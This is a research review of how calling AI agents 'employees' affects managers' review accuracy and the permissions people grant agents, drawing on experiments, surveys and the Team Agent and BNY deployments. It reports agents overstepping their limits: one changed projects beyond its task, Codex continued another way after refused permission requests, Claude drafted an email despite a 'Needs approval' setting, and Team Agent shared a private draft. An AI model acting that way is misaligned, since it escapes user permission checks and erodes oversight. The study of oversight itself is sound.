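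The comparison between firms with and without agents on their organisation charts would be more credible if we knew the researchers had planned it before they saw the data. The public part of Bedard's registry entry lists the three descriptions, the outcomes and a planned sample of about 790, close to the 813 they obtained. It does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. The researchers balanced the groups by profession, how often managers review work and daily AI use, but not by whether their firms had agents on charts. According to Heil, the chart comparison was not the main subgroup comparison that Wiles and colleagues had registered. They did have a theoretical reason for it, which is that "AI employee" may be an empty phrase until an organisation gives it a formal place.

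Wiles and colleagues also tested whether the chart was only a sign of enthusiasm for AI, of a technology firm or of a large firm. If it were, splitting the managers along those lines should produce the same pattern, but it did not. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 3.4 points or less between daily and less frequent AI users, between technology firms and others, and between large and small firms, and none of these differences was significant. These results make the simplest alternative explanations less likely, but the researchers tested one characteristic at a time and did not test seniority.

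The researchers also repeated the analysis with the human employee group as the baseline, to show that the effect is specific to AI employees. This adds less than it seems to, because the model assumes that the human label has the same effect at both kinds of firm. Changing the baseline therefore only rearranges the same equation, and the key estimates are identical. The separate estimates for the human label are more informative, and they are in the opposite direction from those for the AI employee label.

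### What else differed between the descriptions

More than the label changed. The finance managers read the following, and the HR managers read much the same about job descriptions.

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time with the manager | "Recently started using" it | Six months | Six months |
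| Reporting line | None | Reports to the manager | Reports to the manager |
| On the organisation chart | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

The difference in who wrote the drafts may matter most. Managers in the AI tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves using some software, so they had an obvious reason to feel responsible for them. If a firm stopped calling its agent an employee but still had it draft documents without a manager's involvement, the manager might not feel any more responsible.

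Six months of working together might also be a sensible reason to check less, since managers could reasonably assume that a newer system needs more attention. The human employee group partly addresses this possibility, because Alex had also been there for six months, reported to the manager and appeared on the chart, and managers did not check Alex's work less well. But people may draw different conclusions from six months with a person than from six months with a program. To separate the effect of the word "employee" from the rest of the description, a study would need a version in which "your AI tool" has been drafting the documents for six months.

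Some managers also missed or forgot the description. About 76% of the AI tool group later correctly identified who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% of the AI employee group. The analysis still included everyone, which preserves the random assignment but could make a real effect look smaller.

The setting was also artificial. No one's budget depended on the review, and the managers were checking drafts, which can be reviewed before anyone uses them. Many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email or paying a supplier, take effect before anyone reviews them.

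### How the result reached the public

Several public accounts leave out the average result. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), BCG's summary of a Harvard Business Review article, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was "framed as an employee", but omits that this happened only at firms with agents on their org charts. BCG, a consulting firm, employs three of the study's four authors. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article, also presents the effect as if it applied to everyone. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass), written for a research group at MIT, gives the average first and then the exception.

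The March draft's evidence on professional identity and trust comes from its survey, but some accounts say the randomised experiment showed these effects. Rogelberg writes that participants who reviewed the AI employee's work worried more about being replaced and trusted their employers' use of AI less. A short summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also attributes an erosion of "professional identity and trust" to the experiment. In the survey, managers whose leaders call AI a teammate tended to report these feelings. When the researchers varied the label at random, concern about job security hardly changed. The leaders' wording could be causing the worry, but firms that talk this way may also be the ones where jobs are most at risk.

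### Could blame explain the drop?

A simple model, which is not from the study, illustrates how large the effect might be if managers checked only to avoid blame.

Suppose a reviewer who spends time t misses a share m of the errors, where m = e^(−kt). Each extra minute then finds the same fraction of whatever errors are left. Every minute costs the reviewer c. Missing all the errors would bring an amount of blame B, of which the reviewer expects to bear a share s. The reviewer chooses t to make the total cost as small as possible:

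cost = ct + sB × e^(−kt).

The best point to stop is where another minute costs as much as the blame it saves, or c = ksB × e^(−kt). Rearranging gives

m = c / (ksB).

The share of errors missed is therefore proportional to 1/s. A reviewer who expects half as much of the blame will miss twice as many errors, until the expected blame is too small to make checking worthwhile.

At firms with agents on their org charts, managers in the AI tool group took 51% of the accountability and caught 37% of the errors. Since they missed 63%, c / (kB) is 0.63 × 0.51, or about 0.32. With the AI employee label, their share of the accountability fell to 41.7%. Under the model, they would then miss 0.32 / 0.417, or 77%, of the errors and catch 23%. They caught about 30%, a drop of 7 points rather than the predicted 14.

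If managers care only about blame, the shift in blame was therefore more than large enough to explain the drop. Most people presumably have other reasons to check, such as habit or professional pride. If those reasons motivate them as much as an extra 41% share of the blame would, the model matches the observed drop. This match isn't evidence for the model, because a free parameter can always be chosen to fit a single result.

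Comparing firms by size gives a slightly better test. At firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, managers shifted 5.5 points of accountability onto the AI when it was called an employee, and their own share fell from about 63% to 57%. For a manager who normally catches 41% of errors, the simple model predicts that this catch rate will fall by about six points. The average accuracy score at these firms instead rose by half a point, with a standard error of 2.4. So people can shift some of the blame without checking noticeably worse, and the link between accountability and checking may be weaker than the model assumes.

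The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the managers assigned accountability after finishing the review, and some may have blamed the AI because they knew they had done a poor job. They also reported whom they themselves held accountable, whereas the model depends on whom they expect their bosses to blame. In many firms, managers may have no settled expectation about that. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible when AI systems go wrong.

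### Programmers and factory inspectors

Knowing that a machine did the work can also make people check it more. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 28 programmers validate and repair code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and tracked their eye movements. The researchers told one group where the code came from but not the other. Programmers who knew that an AI had written the code searched more, did better and reported a heavier mental workload. Many of those who were not told did not recognise the code as AI-written.

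The programmers had to repair the code themselves, so they could not easily treat the errors as someone else's problem. This may be why an AI label made them more attentive, while the "AI employee" label made some managers less so. But the study of programmers only compared an AI label with no label. It did not test whether they would have treated an AI "colleague" differently from an AI "tool".

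People can pay less attention when they work with a machine, even when they appear to be working just as hard. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected and marked the boards. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People who worked with it found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people who worked alone.

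Both groups looked at nearly all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers concluded that those with a robot partner may have been looking without paying as much attention. Only that group saw the robot's marks, so the work differed as well as the partner, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of thinking of a machine as a teammate. It does suggest that a firm cannot judge how well its managers check an agent's work by the time they spend or the number of pages they open. Planting a few known errors, as Wiles and colleagues did, would be a better test.

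## What decides which permissions people give an agent?

The managers in the organisation chart experiment reviewed documents and didn't have to decide which files an agent could open. People who use coding agents routinely make such decisions, because many of these agents ask before they run a command or change a file. Each answer sets the agent's access. How closely the person checks the request is a separate matter of oversight, and someone may approve a reasonable request without reading it.

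### The action and its setting

The people who decide an agent's permissions care a great deal about what it is trying to do and where. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They based the survey's answer options on the interviews.

| Survey answer | Share of respondents |
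|---|---|
| More likely to allow an agent only to read | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely when the access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| More likely when they trust the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| Less likely to let an agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Less likely when the request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
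| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant full administrator rights | 56.1% |

Some interviewees also said they had become more willing to grant permissions as they got to know an agent. Respondents were less strict about deletion than about sensitive data, and only 23.4% ruled it out altogether. This may be because people can often undo a deletion, whereas a firm cannot take back customer records once they have leaked. One interviewee relied on backups so that they could recover from an agent's mistakes.

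Salerno and colleagues report no factor that concerns what people call the agent or what kind of thing they think it is. The closest is trust in the tool or its vendor. The absence of such a factor is only weak evidence that the category has no effect, because people may not notice its influence on them. The participants also all discussed much the same kind of product, so the category had little chance to vary.

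Decisions about personal data depend on similar details. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with a tool, such as a travel booking service, to carry out a request. The possible answers were always, just this time, not this time and never.

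Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment requests and 22.2% in financial ones. Within travel requests, they chose it 43.9% of the time for the calendar but only 17.8% for cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. A firm that gives an agent one set of permissions for "travel" would therefore ignore a distinction its users care about.

### Granting more than the task needs

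Most participants in Wu and colleagues' study gave the assistant more access than least privilege allows. Nine in ten shared unnecessary data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and only 3% never did. Participants were less likely to withhold data that the task needed, although they often did so with highly sensitive items such as social security numbers.

Some of this over-sharing came from misunderstanding. Before deciding on permissions, participants had to say which data the assistant would need. They shared an unnecessary item about 78% of the time when they thought it was needed, but still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly judged that it wasn't. Better explanations of what a task needs would therefore probably prevent only some of the over-sharing.

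Participants were more guarded when the assistant made mistakes, which it did in five of the 20 questions by asking for data it did not need. The share of participants who chose "always share" at least once was 82.8% for the questions without mistakes and 74.4% for those with them, while the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. "Always share" may have fallen partly because participants had fewer chances to choose it in five questions than in 15. Having fewer chances cannot explain the rise in "never share", but that rise may only mean that people refused to share the unneeded data, not that they trusted the assistant less.

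An agent can also do more than people expect with access they deliberately granted. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The developer could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals.

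### How far past choices predict new ones

Wu and colleagues built a system to predict these decisions, to see whether software could make them for people. It combined a language model, which was given the request, the participant's background and their earlier choices, with a method that finds people who made similar choices. The system correctly predicted 85.1% of all decisions and 94.4% of the roughly one quarter where it was most confident.

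The system's accuracy fell to 66.9% without a participant's earlier choices. That is slightly worse than always guessing "share", since participants agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 cases (69.3%). The system was still useful because it identified about 69% of the refusals, all of which the constant guess would have missed. Adding a participant's choices from one to four earlier queries raised accuracy to 77.7%.

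People therefore seem to have fairly stable sharing habits, which their age, education and stated attitude to privacy predict poorly. Those habits could partly reflect a stable idea of what an AI assistant is, but Wu and colleagues did not measure this. The accuracy figures cover only "always" and "never" answers. When the assistant asked for data it needed, participants chose one of the two one-time answers more than half the time, and those less settled decisions may be harder to predict.

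### Rules that people write for themselves

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether writing rules in advance helps people protect themselves from an agent that asks for too much. The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the participant had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

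One group decided whether to allow or deny each action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each type of action, participants could let the assistant go ahead, make it ask first or forbid the action.

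| | Decided on every action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of required actions remained high in all three groups.

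The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back to them as requests. They approved 133 of these. Another 15 actions went ahead under permissive rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

That explains why the rules did not help much. These participants did even worse than people with no rules because of how they answered the requests. If they had approved 40.3% of the 199 requests, as the group that decided on every action did, about 80 would have gone through. With the 15 automatic approvals, that makes 95 of 245, so they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the people without rules.

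Yan's experiment cannot show why participants who set rules approved more requests. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Selection could explain some of the high approval rate, because participants who strongly objected to an action could forbid it in advance and never see the request. But it cannot explain why they blocked a smaller share of overreach, because that share includes the automatic refusals.

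Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone let the assistant do. Without that action, the contrast is stronger, with approval rates of 32% among people who decided on every action and 61% among those who had written rules.

A firm rule would have worked better for private information than for any other category, because none of the day's tasks required it. Participants could not know this in advance. Of the 35, 23 chose "ask first" and ten chose "never". When the assistant then asked those 23 whether it could read their private messages, 17 said yes.

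Participants also approved actions they had ruled out a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them what an assistant should do in similar situations. In the group with rules, 56 overreach requests concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some of the 61.7% of developers who say they would never grant access to sensitive data might therefore grant it when an agent asks. But Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake, so developers might be stricter with their own files.

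Yan later added people to the rules group without random assignment to increase its size. Among the participants originally assigned at random, the gap between those who wrote rules and those who decided on every action was 25.0 points, but only 16 people had written rules. All the groups felt about equally in control. A firm that asks its staff whether they feel in control of an agent may therefore learn little about what they let it do.

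### The settings that products offer

People can choose only from the permission settings an agent offers. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that these settings differed considerably, even between products from the same company.

| Agent | What users could do | What users could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Stop an AI reviewer from sometimes approving actions under "Needs approval" |
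| Claude Cowork | Grant access to folders on their computer | Withdraw that access from a session within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or deny each action that needed permission | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Give the agent a task in a remote browser | Set any permissions for that browser |
| Codex | Turn automated review on or off | Turn it on for some tools and off for others |

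In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner saw in the browser's technical log that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. A user who thought of Claude as a new employee and wanted to approve everything it did with email would have had to block the email tool altogether.

Such limits reduce how much people's ideas about agents can affect access. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the remote browser would have had the same permissions with a wary user as with a trusting one, because neither could set any. The two could still differ in whether they used the agent and what they asked it to do. Company administrators have more choices, such as which type of account an agent gets, but employees usually have to work within what the administrators set up.

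Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 alternative permission systems proposed in research. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. Without that option, an agent may keep all the access it first received, including access a user granted because they misunderstood what the agent was.

### Approval habits and fatigue

People also change their settings as they gain experience. By default, users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, must approve each action, according to Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from the same research that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News puts the figure at more than 40% for users who have reached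 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* links these interruptions to moments when something seems unusual. These users therefore seem to give the agent more access and oversee it by interrupting instead of approving each step. The figures do not show that they oversee it more overall, because someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who has turned on automatic approval can only interrupt.

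Growing trust could explain the rise in automatic approval, but Anthropic points out that some users may be adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on the agent from the start than those who gave up after ten.

Fatigue probably also affects which permissions people give. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, and another approved requests without much thought when a deadline was close.

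Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure is hard to interpret because most of the requests may be reasonable. A rise in approvals of unreasonable requests after a long run of reasonable ones would be better evidence of fatigue.

Repeated success can have a similar effect, even on people who aren't tired. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described approving commands without examining them. One said they had checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Saving effort this way may be sensible for low-stakes tasks, but good results on one kind of task are little help in deciding whether the agent should have access to something new.

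These habits are a problem for software that learns from past decisions, like the prediction system Wu and colleagues built. Salerno and colleagues argue that such software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If a tired user clicks "allow" 50 times, the software may infer that the user wants the agent to have that access permanently.

### Belief in an AI system and willingness to delegate

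Someone can think an AI system is good at a job and still not want to hand the job over. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning studied this in *Delegating to AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper from June 2026. According to a summary by the blogger Buteau, they asked 199 founders of North American technology startups what share of customer service inquiries they thought AI could answer as well as a skilled person. The founders then rated how likely they would be to delegate the work in each of three ways, and the average ratings were 74.2% for a human working with AI, 42.2% for a human alone and 39.3% for AI alone.

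Colaiacovo and Koning then randomly gave the founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service. Founders who got the optimistic information estimated AI's performance about five percentage points higher than those who got the pessimistic information, and were about four points more willing to delegate to AI alone. If the information worked only by changing those estimates, each one-point increase in a founder's estimate raised willingness to delegate by about 0.8 points.

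Beliefs about AI's performance have a fair effect on founders' willingness to delegate, but they explained only a minority of the differences between founders. Among those who thought AI could match a skilled human on about half of inquiries, willingness to delegate to AI alone still varied widely. Both findings can be true if founders start with very different levels of willingness and good news about AI's performance raises each founder's level somewhat.

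Buteau suggests that the remaining differences reflect factors such as risk tolerance, customer relationships and accountability. Some are probably also noise, because a founder who answers 40% today might answer 55% next week. Whether a founder sees AI as a tool or as a worker may also matter, but the summary doesn't mention any measure of this. A founder who delegates a job must still decide how much access to grant. For example, a founder could hand all customer inquiries to an AI system that can read order histories but cannot issue refunds.

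### An untested link between label and access

No published experiment appears to have varied only what an agent is called and recorded the permissions people then gave it. The organisation chart experiment came close, but it asked managers how much authority an AI system should have, and the "AI employee" label had no clear effect on their answers. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) also came close. Its first experiment randomly assigned 254 people to read about an imaginary assistant called Corion, either with or without autonomy. They then rated such things as whether Corion had a mind, how people should treat it and how cautious they felt about AI. These ratings measure attitudes, and people with different attitudes might still give Corion the same access.

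The experiments on permissions used the same label for every participant. Wu and colleagues presented everyone with a personal assistant, and Yan told all participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". If the word "assistant" had made every participant ten points more willing to approve a request, comparing Yan's groups would not have revealed it. For the same reason, the variation these studies leave unexplained does not measure how much category matters.

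The category people apply to an agent could also affect permissions by changing how they judge the factors they report. Developers say they consider whether a request fits the task, but what seems to fit may depend on what they think the agent is for. A request to read bank transactions looks odd from a tool that books airport rides, but might look reasonable from a personal assistant who manages someone's travel budget. If people think of an employee as having a role and a tool as having a task, calling an agent an "employee" could make more of its requests seem appropriate.

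A label might also mislead people about what a permission will allow. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) examined 102 products marketed as AI agents. Some operated other software for the user, while others mainly produced slides, websites or research. When 31 people new to such agents tried two of them, the agents' abilities often did not match what they expected. Someone who thinks of an agent as a better search engine may not realise that giving it access to a browser can let it buy things.

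If labels do affect access, the effect is probably larger for broad permissions than for single requests. A user asked to approve deleting a particular file can judge that specific action, but someone who grants access to a whole mailbox on the first day has much less information and may rely on what they would give an assistant or a piece of software. This is a guess, but it fits Lee and See's view that judging by category takes less effort than analysing evidence.

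Researchers could test the idea by repeating Yan's simulated day with few changes. They could keep the same 18 actions, ask for a decision on each one, and introduce the assistant as a software tool to some participants and as an employee or contractor to others. They would need more people than Yan had. Yan compared people who decided on every action with people who wrote rules, with about 35 in each group, and the standard error of the difference was about six points. An experiment with that standard error has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points, or 2.8 standard errors. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a ten-point effect would take about 100 people per label, and a five-point effect about 400.

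## What happens when an agent joins a workplace as a teammate?

Qadri and colleagues studied a workplace agent, which they call Team Agent, that worked in more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. The agent often used its access in ways a human colleague would not. Some people came to think of it as an intern or a new hire, and a few teams limited it to work where mistakes would do little harm.

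Team Agent took part in group chats, shared documents, code repositories and bug trackers. It scheduled meetings, filed bugs and summarised long discussions. It also acted without being asked, for example by creating a document when it detected a brainstorming session or privately messaging people about their tone. It produced over 11,000 responses.

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. Eleven were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers sought out both people who liked the agent and people who didn't, so the number who held a view is weak evidence of how common that view was.

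All the authors work at Google, and some of them built Team Agent. A separate group of researchers chose the participants, ran the interviews and analysed them, while the developers saw only the conclusions and anonymised quotations. Participants may still have held back with interviewers from their own company, although many criticised the agent freely.

### A colleague's access

Team Agent had its own service account, so people could share files with it as they would with a person. An administrator in each team chose the folders, documents and bug lists it could open by default. Team members could withdraw access by changing a document's permissions or removing the agent from a chat. They could also add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it.

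These controls governed only what the agent could open, so it could still share things it shouldn't. One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant replied that they couldn't wait to show everyone, and Team Agent posted a link to it. The agent had stayed within its permissions, but a human colleague would probably have realised that the participant wanted to wait. The tag could have prevented the mistake only if the participant had anticipated it.

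The developers kept private conversations with Team Agent out of its context for group chats, which blocked one route for leaks. One participant thought this went too far. People tell a human program manager things in confidence so that the manager can act on them without repeating them, and the agent could not do that.

Some teams used one agent, with one shared memory, in several chats. One participant worried that it might repeat something from a 20-person chat in a chat with 1,500 people. Participants reported no leaks, but such worries led people to move conversations about hiring to places the agent could not see. This reduced the agent's access without changing its permissions, so a firm that audited only the permission settings would not have noticed.

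Thinking of the agent as a teammate may also have made people less comfortable with its access. According to Qadri and colleagues, Team Agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did. Yet several participants felt watched, and one compared it to "big brother". The researchers attribute this discomfort partly to its persona as a peer and partly to its active role in conversations, but the interviews cannot separate the two. People may have objected more to software telling them off for a sarcastic joke than to the word "teammate".

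The teams also had trouble overseeing the agent. In one team, the agent mistook differences between versions for errors and left a series of document comments that took up many developers' time the next morning. In another, it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. The company's software gave people no easy way to isolate, audit or undo what the agent had done, because its designers had assumed users would be people who could explain and reverse their own mistakes.

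The agent could also make people less attentive to one another. One participant said that when Team Agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues stayed silent because they assumed someone was handling it.

### From teammate to "talkative intern"

People disagreed about what Team Agent was, despite its friendly persona. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". A participant from another team rejected the comparison to a teammate, saying that their teammates were humans. Others called it a "talkative intern", a "failing apprentice" or a new hire. Qadri and colleagues interpret these labels as a way of demoting it.

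Intern, apprentice and new hire are all jobs for people, so those participants had changed the agent's rank rather than deciding it was a tool. Rank matters for controls. A firm may call both an intern and a finance director employees, but it gives them very different access and checks their work differently. A survey that asked only whether people saw an agent as a "tool" or a "teammate" would miss these differences in rank.

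Giving the agent a junior rank did not make it clear who was in charge of it. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling them what to do. The agent also did not always get the patience people show a junior colleague. Another participant said that people take the time to explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful straight away.

### Earning autonomy

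Several participants thought an agent should have to earn its autonomy. One pointed out that new employees get easy tasks first and more power once they have done those well. Another said people should be able to trust an agent to follow instructions before letting it act on its own initiative, and complained that Team Agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space".

One team that treated the agent as a new hire gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chats, where members could easily correct its mistakes. Another team used its agent only in what a participant called "walled garden" situations. Qadri and colleagues recommend that designers take the same approach, starting an agent with tight limits on what it does unprompted and giving it more freedom as it proves competent.

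An agent needs a longer record when its errors cost more. In the earlier invoice example, checking every match was worthwhile if more than about 6.7% of matches were wrong. An agent with that error rate would get 44 matches in a row right less than 5% of the time (0.933^44 ≈ 0.047), so a clerk who checks 44 matches and finds no errors has fairly good evidence that full checking is unnecessary. If the firm could tolerate only one error in 1,000, the same reasoning would require about 3,000 matches without an error.

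The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, and Team Agent's users had reason to doubt this. One said the agent was great at debugging but got "all the social norms wrong", a combination that is rare in people. A manager can reasonably judge how a new hire will handle big jobs by the care they take over small ones. With an agent this uneven, a team would need a separate record of its performance on each kind of task.

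An agent's good track record can also go out of date. The developers used the deployment to gather feedback and improve the agent, so a team's experience from the first month may not have applied to the version it was using in the fifth. Users' instructions were hard to track. One participant told the agent to respond less and it agreed, but the participant had no idea where in its memory it had recorded this.

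An agent may also be unable to earn trust the way a junior employee does. For *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experienced software engineers at a large technology company. The engineers expected junior developers to learn from code reviews and colleagues, but saw agents as static tools that improve only when the user guides them. When a junior developer followed a request too literally, they considered it a phase, but they regarded the same fault in an agent as a technical limitation.

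People could still give a static agent more autonomy as they find out what it already does well. But they would have less reason to be patient with its failures, and a team that treats it as a new hire may wait in vain for it to improve.

### Who knows more, the person or the agent?

Whether people treat an agent as a partner or a tool may depend on their own expertise. Dong and colleagues examined 91 files of standing rules that software engineers had written for a coding agent. They also randomly sampled 1,000 prompts from users of a prototyping tool, who ranged from experienced engineers to hobbyists, and analysed the 488 that described how the agent should behave.

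The engineers often gave the agent detailed procedures, such as making the smallest possible change and then running the tests. The prototype builders often used prompts such as "You are an expert full-stack developer." Dong and colleagues infer that people who think they know less than the agent treat it as a partner, while those who think they know much more treat it as a tool or, at best, a junior partner.

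Nobody asked these users how their knowledge compared with the agent's. The two groups also did different work. Mistakes in a prototype usually matter less than mistakes in a company's main codebase, which is reason enough to write fewer rules for a prototype. The inference does fit Team Agent, though. Many of its failures involved the team's unwritten habits, which team members knew far better than the agent did, and some members ranked it as a junior.

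If the inference is right, oversight would suffer, because the people most inclined to treat an agent as an expert would be those least able to spot its mistakes.

### From performance to category to limits

In the experiments with labels, researchers chose a description and measured how people responded. With Team Agent, the agent's behavior also seems to have influenced the label. It talked too much, so someone called it a "talkative intern". Once people see an agent as an intern or a new hire, they can easily justify limiting it, because nobody has to explain why a new hire isn't doing the most important work.

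The interviews support each half of this account better than the whole, because no participant describes a disappointing performance leading to a lower category and then to tighter limits. The participants who called Team Agent an intern or an apprentice were describing its behaviour, but Qadri and colleagues do not report that those participants then cut its access. The team that limited it as it would a new hire may have been cautious from the start.

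The category might also have no effect on an agent's access. A team could restrict an agent because it made mistakes and call it an apprentice for the same reason. Researchers could test this by checking whether the restrictions spread to tasks the agent does well. If a team demoted an agent after some social blunders and then stopped it from debugging code, which it had always done reliably, that would suggest the category was affecting its access. A comparison group of teams using the same agent under an impersonal persona would also help, but this study had none.

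People can tighten an agent's access without changing what they think it is. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified AI companions for personal use. One woman restricted her companion to read-only access because it had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. She was still among the nine who described their companions as romantic partners.

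In the same study, seeing an agent as a partner sometimes led people to give it more access. Another woman went to a lot of trouble to connect her companion to email so that it could write to pen pals on its own. Few employees are likely to feel this way about an invoice agent, but the two cases suggest that people who see an agent as a partner can give it more access out of affection and less after it makes mistakes.

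### "Digital employees" at a bank

The US bank BNY (formerly Bank of New York Mellon) gives some of its AI agents logins and human managers and calls them "digital employees". *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (Bousquette, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, described the first two kinds, which repaired security flaws in code and validated payment instructions. The bank had dozens of these agents in June 2025. *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) put the number at 134 in February 2026.

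Agents described as employees appear to have much narrower access than the word "employee" suggests. Bousquette reported that each copy of an agent works within a particular team, so that none has broad access to the company's information. According to Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, the bank's first dedicated payments agent only corrected addresses on international payments. It worked out, for example, whether "York" meant a place in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, then checked the country code and submitted the corrected payment for a person to review. The bank kept the task narrow to make the agent easier to trust and audit.

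| | Team Agent | BNY's digital employees |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own service account | A login, an employee number and an avatar |
| Access | Chats, folders and documents that the team shared with it | Narrow work within one team |
| Checking | People often found mistakes after it had acted | A person reviews corrected payments and approves code repairs |
| Supervision | An administrator set its access, but several people could instruct it | A named supervisor assigns tasks and reviews output |

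Both organisations put an agent among their staff but gave it very different controls. Team Agent was partly an experiment in how much initiative an agent should take, whereas a misdirected payment at BNY could delay an enormous transfer. Those circumstances probably explain the difference, and the words "teammate" and "employee" probably had little to do with it. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* argues that a bank of BNY's importance needs least-privilege access, continuous monitoring and a log of every action once agents touch a regulated process. BNY would presumably need those controls whatever it called its agents.

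At BNY, an agent's category also depends partly on the access the bank gives it. BNY's *AI in the Next Phase* (2025) distinguishes personal agents, which help staff with specific tasks, from digital employees, which can work autonomously. In Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), chief executive Robin Vince described a digital employee as an AI system that the bank has given a login and an email address. It would therefore be circular to conclude that BNY's agents got their own logins because people thought of them as employees.

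An agent's named manager may not be the person who checks its work. Picker and Shah reported that Rachel Lewis, then head of payment operations, oversaw nine digital employees and thousands of people. She could hardly have reviewed everything herself, so other staff presumably did much of the checking.

Managers at the bank track their agents' performance on a dashboard that includes how often reviewers approve the output. The approval rate partly measures the reviewers, which makes it a less reliable basis for giving an agent more autonomy. Microsoft describes a period when reviewers sent back some of the payments agent's responses because they were used to doing the work differently, even though the responses weren't wrong. Conversely, reviewers who approve output by reflex would give a poor agent a high approval rate.

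Most of what is public about these controls comes from BNY's executives or from companies with a stake in how the bank is portrayed. Microsoft and OpenAI both supply the bank with AI, and Forrester worked with it for months on a case study. OpenAI (2025) describes separate boards that review a proposed system's use of data and its readiness for release, which suggests that the bank takes the risks seriously. But none of these accounts includes the number of errors that human reviewers miss. BNY lists its agents in the corporate directory, so it resembles the firms in the organisation chart experiment where the "AI employee" label made managers less careful.

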